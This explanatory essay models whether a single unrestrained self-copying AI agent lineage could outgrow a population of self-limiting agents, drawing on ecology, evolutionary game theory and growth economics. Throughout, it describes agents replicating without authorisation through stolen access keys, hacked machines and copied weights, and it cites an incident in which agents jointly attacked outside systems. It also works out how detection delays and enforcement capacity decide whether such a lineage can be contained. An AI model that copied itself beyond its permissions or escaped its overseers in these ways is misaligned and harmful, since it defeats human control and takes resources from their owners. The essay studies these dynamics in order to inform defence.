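# Can one unrestrained replicator outgrow a population of self-limiting AI agents?

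## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, usually by pairing a language model with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. Because an agent is software, it can start another agent, which can start more. The number of agents depends partly on choices. A developer can write a limit into the design, an operator can refuse to pay for more copies, and a sufficiently capable agent might decide on its own not to start more.

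The question concerns a world in which nearly all AI agents limit their own copying. They start copies when a job needs them and shut the copies down when the job ends. One lineage instead copies itself whenever it can. Does that lineage eventually run most of the world's computers, or can everyone else find and contain it? A lineage that keeps doubling will eventually overtake any population that stays the same size. But it can keep doubling only while it finds more computers to run on, which depends partly on what the owners of those computers do.

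### Where the picture comes from

The cooperative side of this question draws mostly on the work of the engineer Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that very capable AI need not be a single mind with goals of its own. Drexler expected "comprehensive AI services", a widening range of systems that each perform some task, including developing new services. Agents are one kind of product among others in this scheme. His standard example is a translation system, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but would still take in one text, put out another and stop. A talk he gave a year earlier, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), described such services as performing tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". A service with a bounded task has no use for extra copies once it has finished, so its restraint comes from the task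 rather than from a rule about copying.

In the same talk, Drexler gave a reason why powerful parties might leave one another alone. He called outcomes that almost everyone would prefer to the present "Paretotopian", and his argument for them is mostly arithmetic. If two parties each hold half of one unit of resources, and the total grows by 50% but one party takes 90% of it, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still ends up with 100, two hundred times what it started with. Drexler also assumed, for illustration, that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. On that assumption, taking 90% instead of half makes the winner's gain almost two and a half times as large in the 50% case. In the thousandfold case it adds only about 9%, which few would risk a war to get.

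The logarithm matters because an agent that values its millionth copy as much as its first would see 900 units as nearly twice as good as 500, and abundance would give it no reason to stop. Drexler returned to the argument in a later article of the same name, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. There he listed the desire for power over others as a remaining problem and made the whole prospect depend on defence, rather than trust, to keep one party's wealth from endangering another's security. He wanted the world to prepare before any dangerous agent appears by setting attack and defence designs against each other in simulation, deploying the resulting security systems with ample resources, and then watching for physical threats and blocking them. He called this an abstract sketch of an objective and gave no estimate of what the preparation would cost.

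The worry about fast copiers predates the proposal. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists racing for stars that nobody owns and found that selection leaves the fastest spreaders at the frontier. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied similar reasoning to minds that run as software. If some of them spend resources on leisure, art or friendship while others put everything into multiplying, the multipliers prevail even if they start as a small minority. Bostrom thought only a single top-level authority could prevent this. Later writers have applied the argument to AI systems that compete for business from companies and armed forces.

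Bostrom wanted to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, not to predict this outcome. He said that the multipliers win "by assumption", because he had supposed them to be the fitter type. The question to settle is whether they would be fitter in a world where others are looking for them.

History has examples on both sides. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes the spread of farming as a change that competition imposed and hardly anyone would have chosen. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, and over thousands of years they displaced the hunter-gatherers or converted them to farming. Yet Assadi also gives an example of restraint that has persisted. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies, and their neighbours have not taken them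 over. One explanation is that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to eliminate such choices. If so, the restraint would survive only temporarily.

### A village common

A few terms recur in all of the evidence, and the example of a village with a shared pasture can introduce them. Each family also has its own fenced field. The families agree to keep no more than ten sheep each on the shared pasture.

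Sheep are *replicators*, things that make copies of themselves which can make further copies. A flock that stays at ten corresponds to a *self-limiting agent*, which could make more copies than it does but holds back by design, agreement or choice. If one family stops limiting its flock, that flock corresponds to the *defector*, meaning an agent that copies itself without the limit the others observe, together with all its descendants. Everyone else, including the other flocks, their families and the village council, makes up the *restrained majority*.

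If the uncounted flock grows from a few animals among hundreds, ecologists would call that an *invasion*, the growth of a rare type from very small numbers in a population of another type. The word doesn't imply hostility. An invasion is possible when the rare type has a positive *invasion growth rate*, which is its growth rate while it is still rare. At first the flock lives on *unclaimed resources*, the grass that nobody's sheep were eating. If the villagers count animals at the gate and impound the extras, or stop selling that family winter hay, they are practicing *enforcement*, which means detecting defectors and either removing them or cutting off their resources.

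### Copying is cheap and running is not

The comparison with sheep is misleading in one respect, because a lamb takes months to be born and longer to mature, while a copy of a program is complete at once. Bostrom pointed out in 2004 that a population of software minds could therefore double in days or less. He added that no economy grows that fast, so with unlimited copying the average income per copy would fall until most copies could not afford to make another. Almost immediately, growth would be limited by whatever pays for running the copies rather than by copying speed.

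*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a population as the active systems that can help to add further active systems. Copying a model's weights (the large file of numbers that training produces) doesn't increase the population, and neither does moving an agent to a different server. A controller with a dozen internal helpers counts as one member if they act as one. The population grows only when another complete system is working, with a model, tools, memory and a budget of computing time ("compute").

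An agent without permission could get that package in several ways. Crawley and Tanaka mention stolen access keys, which let a program run a model at someone else's expense, and hacked machines, which then run a freely downloadable model. An agent might also copy its own weights to an outside server. A defector could also stay within the law by selling services and renting its hardware, and its growth would then depend on its profit. A copy that earns less than it costs to run loses money for its lineage, however fast the file copies.

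A population's growth rate is the number of additions per existing copy, per unit of time, minus the *removal rate*, which is the share of active copies lost in that time through accident, lack of money or compute, or shutdown. This calculation does not include the cost of duplicating the file. Suppose each copy has a one-in-ten chance every week of completing an expansion that yields two new copies. This adds an average of 0.2 copies per existing copy each week. The population then grows by 5% a week if the removal rate is 15% a week, and shrinks by 5% a week if it is 25%.

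### Two senses of "outcompeted"

The claim that the defector would "take over" can mean either of two outcomes, which Bostrom distinguished. In one, the faster type gradually acquires the slower type's resources until the slower type has nothing left and dies out, as happened to most hunter-gatherers. In the other, the slower type survives indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but makes up a shrinking share of the population and holds a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

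The second can happen without the first. For example, the restrained majority could hold 100 units of compute and defend them perfectly, while the defector starts with 1 unit and doubles its compute every month by moving into capacity that nobody else uses.

| Month | Majority holds | Defector holds | Majority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 76% |
| 7 | 100 | 128 | 44% |
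| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 9% |

Nobody has taken anything from the majority. In the village, this is like one family's sheep covering the common while every fenced field stays as it was. But the example requires 1,023 units of unclaimed compute. With only 31, the defector would have reached 32 units in month five and stopped growing, unless it could take compute that belonged to others.

A growing majority still loses share if the defector grows faster. At 2% a month for the majority and 5% for the defector, the two reach the same size after about 159 months. By then the majority is about 23 times its starting size, but it is still being outcompeted in the second sense.

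Bostrom thought it would be a disaster if fast copiers outgrew the slower type, even if the slower type kept everything it had, because the copiers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile. That is a judgement about the distant future of the universe, and it matters less in a dispute over spare server time. A more practical concern is that the slower type may be harmed as its share shrinks, because a richer rival can outbid it for resources and wars often go to the side that can spend more. Bostrom doubted that the slower type could protect its property from a much larger rival in the long run, but he did not show that it couldn't.

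### Three questions that evidence can address

"Will it dominate?" is too coarse a question to test. It contains at least three, and the answers need not agree.

*Can a lone defector get started?* While a defector's lineage is rare, it has to gain copies faster than it loses them, and when only one or two exist, a single shutdown can wipe it out whatever its average growth rate. Mathematical models can define this condition exactly but cannot supply the numbers that go into it. Tests on current AI agents come closer to supplying them, because testers can observe whether an agent completes each step, from obtaining a server to starting a working copy on it. However, these tests usually don't include anyone trying to remove the copy. In experiments on microbes and other living populations, a rare, unrestrained type does compete against a restrained one for many generations, but microbes don't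 plan and cannot rent servers.

*Can it keep growing?* Early success is little evidence that it can, because unclaimed resources run down and a large population is easier to notice than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka hold both effects constant in their basic model and suggest letting them vary as an extension. Much then depends on the *detection delay*, the time between the start of unrestrained copying and the first effective response. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without help, provide the best record of what happens when owners try to remove self-copying software, although past worms could not rewrite their own methods when a defence worked. Simulations with copying programs and language-model agents allow growth and policing to run together under controlled conditions, but in a world the experimenter made up. A lineage that filled every existing data centre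 would need factories and power plants to grow further, so engineering estimates for self-replicating machines are also relevant.

*Can it take what others already hold?* This question has the least evidence. The answer depends partly on attack and defence, and partly on whether the restrained majority can act together once it sees the threat. Break-ins by worms and AI agents show that owners have lost control of some machines for a while, but not that they could lose most of them for good. We therefore have to rely largely on strategic argument. Drexler points out that abilities that would look overwhelming today give an agent no special power if its rivals have them too, so what matters is the defector's lead over everyone else combined.

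The third question also bears on the first. Nearly every computer has an owner, so a defector that cannot pay for a server has to steal its first one, which already means taking what others hold on a small scale. Compute counts as unclaimed when nobody uses or defends it, so a neglected machine with an old password qualifies. How much of the world's compute is unclaimed in this sense is an empirical question, and the restrained majority can reduce the amount by securing its machines.

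## Growth models without enforcement

Suppose nobody looks for the defector or deliberately shuts down its copies. Some copies still crash, run out of money or lose their servers, but the removal rate does not rise in response to the defector's growth. Hanson and Bostrom both had worlds like this in mind. Part of their conclusion follows from arithmetic alone, and the rest depends on who holds the resources and whether growth rates stay constant.

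### From growth rates to shares

Let C be the number of copies that the restrained majority runs, and D the number in the defector's lineage. If the two grow at constant rates r_C and r_D, then after a time t the first has multiplied by e^(r_C t) and the second by e^(r_D t), where e is about 2.718. Dividing the second by the first gives the odds, meaning the number of defector copies for each majority copy:

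D(t) / C(t) = D(0) / C(0) × e^((r_D − r_C)t)

At odds of 1, the defector makes up half of all copies, and at odds of 99, it makes up 99%. How fast the odds change depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so a defector that shrinks by 1% a month still gains share on a majority that shrinks by 3%.

If one defector starts alongside a million capped agents whose number never changes (r_C = 0), and its lineage doubles every month, defectors will equal the capped agents in number after about 20 months, because twenty doublings make 1,048,576. With a growth advantage of only 1% a year, this would take the natural logarithm of a million (13.8) divided by 0.01, or about 1,380 years.

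| Defector's growth advantage | Reaches 1% of copies | Draws level | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month | 13 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 10% a month | 7.7 years | 11.5 years | 15.3 years |
| 10% a year | 92 years | 138 years | 184 years |
| 1% a year | 920 years | 1,380 years | 1,840 years |

In every row, the defector takes half as long to reach 1% of the population as it does to reach 99%. Growth rates matter far more than starting numbers. Starting with a thousand copies instead of one only halves the defector's time to parity, and a majority ten times as large delays a defector that doubles monthly by little more than three months. Almost anything could change the growth rates over 1,380 years, so a proof that a slightly faster copier eventually wins has little practical meaning.

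Real growth rates also fluctuate, so the choice of average matters. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose copies share weights and infrastructure, so that one fault can hit all of them in the same period. It shows that the formula still holds in the long run if each growth rate is the average *logarithm* of the growth factor. Using the average growth factor instead can reverse the result. For example, a lineage that doubles in four periods out of five and loses 95% of its copies in the fifth grows by an average factor of 1.61 per period. But the four doublings multiply it by 16 and the loss divides it by 20, so it shrinks by a fifth over five typical periods. An all-out copier that runs identical software on one provider's servers could outgrow the majority in most months and still fall behind in the long run.

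### Whether a rare type can get in

A rare defector barely affects anybody else, so ecologists and game theorists can hold the established population fixed and ask how a few newcomers would fare in it. This method is called invasion analysis.

In game theory, a strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone follows it, any rare alternative earns less. If an alternative earns exactly as much against the majority, the majority's strategy must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. A cap of ten copies per owner fails this test if an eleventh copy can find an idle server and earn more than it costs, because the owner who starts it does better than owners who keep to the cap. Deliberately removing defectors could change the payoff, but without that the cap is stable only if owners gain nothing by breaking it.

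A strategy that displaces one rival can also lose to another. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares people who use no AI, those who use it to complement their own skills, and those who use it as a substitute. Both kinds of AI use spread among non-users, but substituters can invade a population of complementers. So even if self-limiting agents spread easily through an economy that had no agents before, that wouldn't show they could resist agents without limits.

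Ecologists use the invasion growth rate, which *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) treats as a long-term average, so it has to include bad periods as well as good ones. *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (2025), which models populations that suffer repeated disturbances, takes the average over a complete cycle, including the disturbance. For example, if a lineage living on office computers left running overnight grows by 30% each night and loses 40% when people return in the morning, it shrinks to 78% of its previous size each day.

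According to the same 2022 paper, ecologists cannot assign an invasion growth rate where the environment changes strongly in one direction, because there is no stable set of conditions to average over. This limit affects AI in particular, since the amount of compute in the world, its price and its security are all changing in this way. A defector's growth rate is therefore an estimate for a particular period, and a failed invasion this year doesn't show that one would fail next year.

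### Resources that nobody holds

The amount of room that the majority leaves open can decide whether the invasion growth rate is positive. Suppose the world's computers could run five million agents and the majority runs one million. Each defector copy makes one new copy a month when every slot is open to it, and proportionally fewer when fewer slots are. Each copy also has a 10% monthly removal rate. If u is the share of all slots open to a newcomer, the rare defector grows at

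r_D = 1 × u − 0.1

In one version of this world, the other four million slots are idle and unguarded. Then u is 0.8, the growth rate is 0.7 a month, and the lineage doubles about once a month. It stops growing at 3.5 million copies, when only 10% of slots remain open and new copies just replace losses. The majority still has its one million agents, but they are now 22% of the combined population.

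In the other version, the majority also runs just one million agents, but the owners of the remaining machines keep nearly all of them locked, reserved or switched off. Only 250,000 slots are open, so u is 0.05 and the growth rate is minus 5% a month. On average, the lineage shrinks from its first copy. The majority copies itself no more than before, and nobody hunts for the defector. The outcome differs because the owners keep enough slots closed that fewer than 500,000 are open, the level below which the lineage shrinks.

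The standard ecological equations have the same structure. *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species* (2023) calculates a newcomer's growth rate as 1, its rate with no competitors, minus a term for each established species. That term is the species' abundance multiplied by how strongly it slows the newcomer's growth. A small population can therefore keep a newcomer out if each member slows the newcomer's growth enough.

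In nature, established species often keep others out by consuming the resources they would need. *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (2011) considers a resident species that has used its resources down to the level where it just replaces its losses. Whether a rare invader can spread then depends on how well it grows on what is left. If it has no advantage over the resident there, its net growth is also zero and it cannot establish itself. A self-limiting population stops before its resources fall to that level, so it lacks this protection and has to replace it with ownership, locks or prices.

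Prices are a weak barrier in one respect, because owners of idle servers usually want to rent them out, and anyone who can pay can rent one. The amount of compute a defector can get therefore depends on how much its copies can earn and how little they need. A slimmed-down model that runs on old office machines could use hardware that the majority's agents cannot.

An unrestrained replicator can also grow by filling vacancies. *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion* models two species that spread between neighbouring sites on a grid, an invader with a propagation rate of 0.8 and a resident with a rate of 0.7. Individuals of both species die at a rate of 0.1 and leave empty sites. The resident holds the grid only temporarily. After a waiting time, a cluster of invaders takes hold, and after a further time it grows to dominance. A self-limiting majority can therefore lose resources it already occupies.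 If its machines fail or their owners go bankrupt, someone has to take over the vacant capacity before the defector does.

A defector that must cover its costs from its own earnings faces another constraint. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) studies "strategic replicators", lasting lineages that control a budget and decide how many copies to run. A process such as a market moves capacity toward lineages that perform better, typically those with a higher return on compute. If the lineages don't affect one another too strongly, selection eliminates the types that earn less than they could. The winners in this model need not be the lineages that copy the most. Suppose a thousand copies each earn $12 a day and cost $10, but adding another thousand would lower earnings to $9 per copy. A lineage that stops at a thousand can save and expand later, while one that continues loses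 money. This restraint doesn't depend on an agreement, but it lasts only as long as extra copies are unprofitable.

### A single copy can die by chance

Even where conditions favour the defector, its first copy may fail before making a second. Suppose each copy makes new copies one at a time at a rate b, disappears at a rate d, and does so independently of the others. Let q be the probability that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either a loss, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two copies, and the lineage ends only if both of their lines die out, which has probability q × q. So

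q = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d)) × q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. The extinction probability is d/b if d is less than b, and 1 otherwise. A lineage that starts with n copies goes extinct only if all n lines die out, so when d is less than b, its extinction probability is (d/b)^n.

| Losses per birth (d/b) | Extinction from 1 copy | From 10 copies | From 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
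| 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

With one birth and 0.9 losses per copy per month, the average lineage grows by about 10% a month, but nine out of ten lineages die out. Because the average includes the extinct lineages, a surviving one is typically about ten times as large as the exponential formula predicts, which is equivalent to nearly two years of extra growth at this rate.

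A single unrestrained lineage may die out by chance, but if enough of them start, at least one is likely to last. If each has a 90% probability of dying out, 22 independent attempts have about a 90% probability of producing at least one lasting lineage. In a world with very many agents, the number of unrestrained lineages that start could matter more than whether any one of them survives.

The independence assumption overstates the defector's chance of survival. Ten copies that run through one stolen account are more like a single copy, because closing the account stops all ten. Lo and Zhao describe faults that hit every copy with the same weights or infrastructure, and these can destroy a lineage long after it has grown too large for ordinary bad luck to wipe out. The formula also assumes that a lone copy can reproduce as well as a copy in a crowd. If copies need one another's help, as in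 Crawley and Tanaka's model, a group below a critical size shrinks, even if it is fairly large.

### When larger parties grow faster

The models above leave out increasing returns, because they give each party a growth rate that does not increase with its size. A larger economy can support more research and more specialised factories. If AI systems can do the research and run the factories, extra output can pay for more AI labour, which produces more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger.

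Tom Davidson worked through the consequences in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. Davidson replaced this with a curve on which the growth rate is proportional to output:

Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − k × Y(0) × t)

Here Y is output and k is a constant. An economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, so every initial lead widens. Output in the formula reaches infinity in finite time, so the formula can only describe a period before physical limits set in.

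This curve reverses the earlier result when a defector starts with one unit of resources and the majority starts with a million. By the time the majority has grown a thousandfold, the defector has grown by about one part in a million. With returns like these, the defector can outgrow the majority only if its growth advantage is large enough to make up for a million-to-one difference in size.

The majority benefits from increasing returns only if it expands. If it stays at a million units, the defector grows ever faster without competition and eventually overtakes it. The majority can still expand if it limits only unauthorised copying, because its agents can refuse to copy themselves while their owners build data centres, improve software and start more agents as work requires. It gives up its increasing returns if it limits its total size.

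Davidson then considered trade, which makes the trading bloc the unit that grows, rather than the single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world formed a bloc, that bloc would outgrow it. To outgrow everybody else, a party must start with more than half of world output. Davidson thought this plausible for a country that led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. The threshold is a severe obstacle for a lone lineage of agents, as long as the rest of the world trades among itself and not with the lineage.

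A country that refused to trade would first have to replace essential imports, such as the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson expected this to reduce output in the short run but thought a country might accept the loss, especially if output was soon doubling every year or faster. Independence would be even harder for a defector, because it would start without any factories.

The objection Davidson took most seriously is that technology spreads, so those behind can copy discoveries the leader had to make. To prevent this, a leading country would have to stop its companies from selling profitable products abroad and keep out spies and hackers. Davidson expected a good deal of copying by default, because the most valuable use of AI would be to combine it with factories and workers that are mostly in other countries. A defector could catch up by copying the majority's best methods, but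 the majority could also copy anything better the defector invents, which would shrink the defector's growth advantage and lengthen all the times in the first table. Copying methods doesn't remove the difference in restraint, however, since the majority could know exactly how the defector multiplies and still choose not to do it.

Davidson also asked whether a majority could split. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thought a shared ideology, binding commitments or a government could keep the winning bloc together. The restrained majority likewise has its size advantage only while its members act as one economy.

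Unclaimed resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson noted that a party that claimed the rest while ahead would stay ahead even after its rivals matched its technology. It is less clear whether a party with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the new resources. If it could not, claiming them would only preserve dominance it already had.

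Davidson's appendix on companies comes closest to the case of a single defector. It imagines a company that briefly has a monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion. Davidson doubted that capital could grow so fast immediately after general AI arrives and estimated a doubling time of about a year. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow. Davidson later judged fast doubling more plausible if AI first improves its own software very rapidly, but still called the company scenario unlikely.

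The company starts with 1/400 of the world's capital and nearly all of the world's best AI. A stray agent on a rented server would have neither, but an unrestrained lineage inside a leading AI company might have both, so the defector's starting position matters a great deal once returns increase with size. Davidson also counted government intervention among the main obstacles for such a company. The company would have to lobby hard against it, because its government would have strong national security reasons to stop a firm that could convert its industrial power into military power.

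### Natural selection or breeding

Researchers also dispute where a defector would come from. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish ones. His argument relied on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, their differences affect how many successors they have, and successors resemble their predecessors. AI systems that compete for customers meet all three. Companies and governments under pressure will adopt whichever agents work best and give them more independence. Hendrycks expected those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality. Selection could produce these traits quickly because software generations are short.

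Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accepted that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but denied that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but people have bred many kinds of dogs for obedience, and a dog that attacks people often leaves no offspring. On this view, a population is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. So far, people have decided which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, and they mostly want obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich pointed to aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers cared about safety. They added that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

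Domestication also suggests that a restrained population can grow quickly. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle became numerous because people wanted more of them and gave them land, not because they bred more freely than wild animals. Agents that never copy themselves could multiply in the same way if people with money and compute wanted more of them. In the share formula, r_C would then depend on demand and could exceed r_D.

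Boudry and Friederich compared AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, as a lone defector would, to farm animals that have "gone feral" and breed on their own. They conceded that if such systems competed over many generations, selection could produce the traits that Hendrycks fears, which could gravely endanger human societies. They thought that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, so that selection would not be blind. A lineage that grows faster than the others gains share in either case.

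The remaining disagreement is about how easily an escape could happen. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They consider the comparison with livestock too reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as milk and coat colour, which have little to do with whether they can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which narrows the intelligence gap that lets people control them. Anyone can also copy and modify a freely downloadable model.

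Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that chess programs have long surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control, and that selection by many breeders with different aims is still breeding rather than blind natural selection. The chess comparison is weak, because a program that only outputs moves cannot rent a server. The point about many breeders is a stronger argument against selfishness arising everywhere at once than against a single defector, because only one breeder has to be careless or malicious to produce a defector. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or on purpose, and would ban self-replicating agents. He expects a long contest between feral systems and defenders rather than a takeover, which assumes that there will be defenders.

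*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures, because breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* grants this but replies that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. The extinction formula gives a reason to side with Müller and colleagues on this point. Even if each system has only a small chance of starting an unrestrained lineage, many systems together can start many, and only one has to survive.

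Lo and Zhao modelled selection by people with explicit thresholds. An agent can put all its resources into making more copies or use a fraction c of them for a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned". As with a limit on copying, the agent gives up copies it could have made, though the two are not the same. In each cycle of training and deployment, a shared failure hits the whole lineage with probability p. People can then help restore the copies, and they favour those that served them.

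If people help all copies equally, selection never favours the aligned choice, even when it makes humanity richer and more able to support AI, because every lineage benefits but only the aligned one gives up yield. People have to direct their help to aligned agents. If the only reward is restoration after failures, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is at most p/c, where p is the chance of failure per cycle and c measures how much aligned behaviour reduces an agent's yield. If p is 2% and c is 10%, the maximum is 20%, and people must treat agents correctly about 86% of the time to get any aligned behaviour. Regular rewards work better: if people are right 90% of the time and offer a bonus worth at least 12.5% of an agent's normal yield, selection favours complete alignment. These percentages depend on assumed inputs, but they show that modest errors in judging agents can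 remove the incentive.

Judging how agents behave takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so each person would rather leave it to others. Lo and Zhao found that targeted help can die out for this reason even while it is still useful.

The incentive also disappears when a lineage can recover without people. With the same 2% and 10% and perfect judgement, selection stops favouring any aligned behaviour once a lineage's own capacity to restore its copies reaches about a fifth of what humans provide. A defector that keeps backups on servers it pays for itself may well be beyond that point. Withholding help would not slow it much, so anyone who wanted to stop it would have to take away its copies or servers.

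## Growth models with detection and enforcement

Enforcement enters the growth equation as an extra loss. Let r_D be the defector's monthly growth rate after ordinary losses such as crashes and unpaid bills, and let h be the rate at which enforcers remove its copies. The number of copies, D, then changes at the rate

dD/dt = (r_D − h) × D

so the lineage shrinks whenever h is larger than r_D. A lineage that doubles every month has an r_D of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Enforcers who work steadily through the month therefore need at least 69 removals a month for every 100 copies. If they make a single sweep at the end of each month, they have to remove half of what they find, because the population will have doubled since the last sweep.

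Holding the defector's *share* steady takes less enforcement. If the majority grows by 5% a month and the defector by 12%, removing 7% of the defector's copies a month is enough, because both then grow by 5%. But the number of defector copies still rises, and so does the enforcers' workload.

Removals that are too slow to stop an established lineage can still end a young one. Suppose each copy makes an average of one new copy a month and is lost to ordinary causes at a rate of 0.307 a month, which again gives a net growth rate of 0.693. A lineage that starts from one copy has a 31% chance of dying out. If routine checks by hosting companies add 0.4 to the loss rate, the average lineage still grows at a rate of about 0.3 a month, but 71% of lineages die out.

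### What a delay costs

Real enforcers can handle only a limited number of cases a month, so it matters when they start. A lineage that begins with one copy and doubles every month has 2^12, or about 4,100, copies after a year with no response. Enforcers must then remove more than 2,800 copies a month (0.693 × 4,096) just to stop it growing.

| Delay before the first response | Copies by then | Removals a month needed to stop growth |
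|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64 | 44 |
| 12 months | 4,096 | 2,839 |
| 18 months | 262,144 | about 182,000 |
| 24 months | 16.8 million | 11.6 million |

A team that can remove R copies a month can eliminate the lineage only if it has fewer than R / r_D copies when the team starts. With a capacity of 1,000 a month, the limit is about 1,440 copies, which this lineage reaches after ten and a half months. Doubling the team's capacity gives it only one more month to start. The team's limited capacity therefore creates a threshold size below which the lineage shrinks and above which it grows, even if the copies never help one another.

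A team that removes copies only slightly faster than they replicate needs far more time and more removals than a larger team. Against 4,096 copies, a team that removes 3,000 a month needs more than four months and about 12,700 removals, because the survivors keep copying themselves. A team twice as large finishes in under a month after about 5,500 removals. These figures assume that each copy has to be removed separately, as it would if the copies ran on thousands of separately hacked machines rather than under a shared account that a provider could close.

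The length of the delay depends partly on how easy the lineage's copies are to notice. If each copy has a 1% risk of being noticed per month, the expected number of sightings reaches one after about six months, when there are about 70 copies. If the risk is 0.1%, this takes nine and a half months and the lineage has about 700 copies. Being ten times harder to notice gains the lineage little more than three months, but leaves the enforcers with ten times as many copies to remove. A sighting also reveals only one copy, and someone still has to work out that there are other copies elsewhere.

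Network researchers faced the same problem with computer worms. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, examined what defenders would need to contain self-propagating code. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, divided reaction time into the time needed to detect the activity, inform the participants and activate the blocks, and took 24 hours as a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response. Whether a response is fast enough depends on the doubling time. In a day, a lineage that doubles monthly grows by about 2%, while one that doubles hourly would multiply by 16.8 million if it could find enough machines.

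### When copies help one another

In the models so far, each copy has the same chance of reproducing whether it works alone or among thousands. Crawley and Tanaka dropped that assumption, partly in response to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents pooled what they knew about software flaws and attacked outside systems together.

They began with agents that work alone. During an attempt to add agents, which takes an average time τ, each of N agents succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ new agents on average, and over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members. Then

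τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

and the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. This ratio of losses to additions, or "loss ratio" for short, is the chance of success at which the population just replaces itself. The number of agents has no effect on the condition, because a thousand agents make a thousand times as many additions as one agent and suffer a thousand times as many losses.

In the collaborative version, all N agents work on one shared attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ agents for every existing one, as might happen if one discovery opened a door that each agent could then use. The equation becomes

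τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

and the population size now matters if larger groups succeed more often.

To find out how p(N) might behave, Crawley and Tanaka treated the attempt as a search through a branching tree of actions. The agents must find an opening, gain access, obtain a model and a machine to run it on, and get the new agent working, and at each step there are several things to try. They assumed that searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, while multiplying the work by a fixed factor. If the agents divide the search without duplicating one another's work, the amount they can do is proportional to their number. It follows that

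p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate that testers measured in a group of N_ref agents. The exponent β, the "collaboration gain", measures how much a larger group helps, since doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to the loss ratio gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

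In the main example, testers find that 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts. The loss ratio is 0.20 and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. The success rate rises to 12% with 32 agents, 14% with 64, 16% with 128, 18% with 256 and just over 20% with 512. The formula puts the threshold for growth at about 463 agents. Testers would see the group of 16 shrink and might conclude that the model was safe, but a group of 500 copies of the same agent would grow.

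Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish lived longer in a group than alone. Growth is slow at first. If each success adds one agent per existing agent, a population of 1,000 in this example grows by about 2% per attempt, and a population of 10,000 by about 8%.

Small changes in losses have a large effect on the threshold. At a loss ratio of 0.25, the formula gives 16 × (0.90 / 0.75)^(1/0.035), or about 2,900 agents, more than six times as many as before.

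| Loss ratio | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 80 |
| 0.20 | about 460 |
| 0.25 | about 2,900 |
| 0.30 | about 21,000 |
| 0.40 | about 1.7 million |

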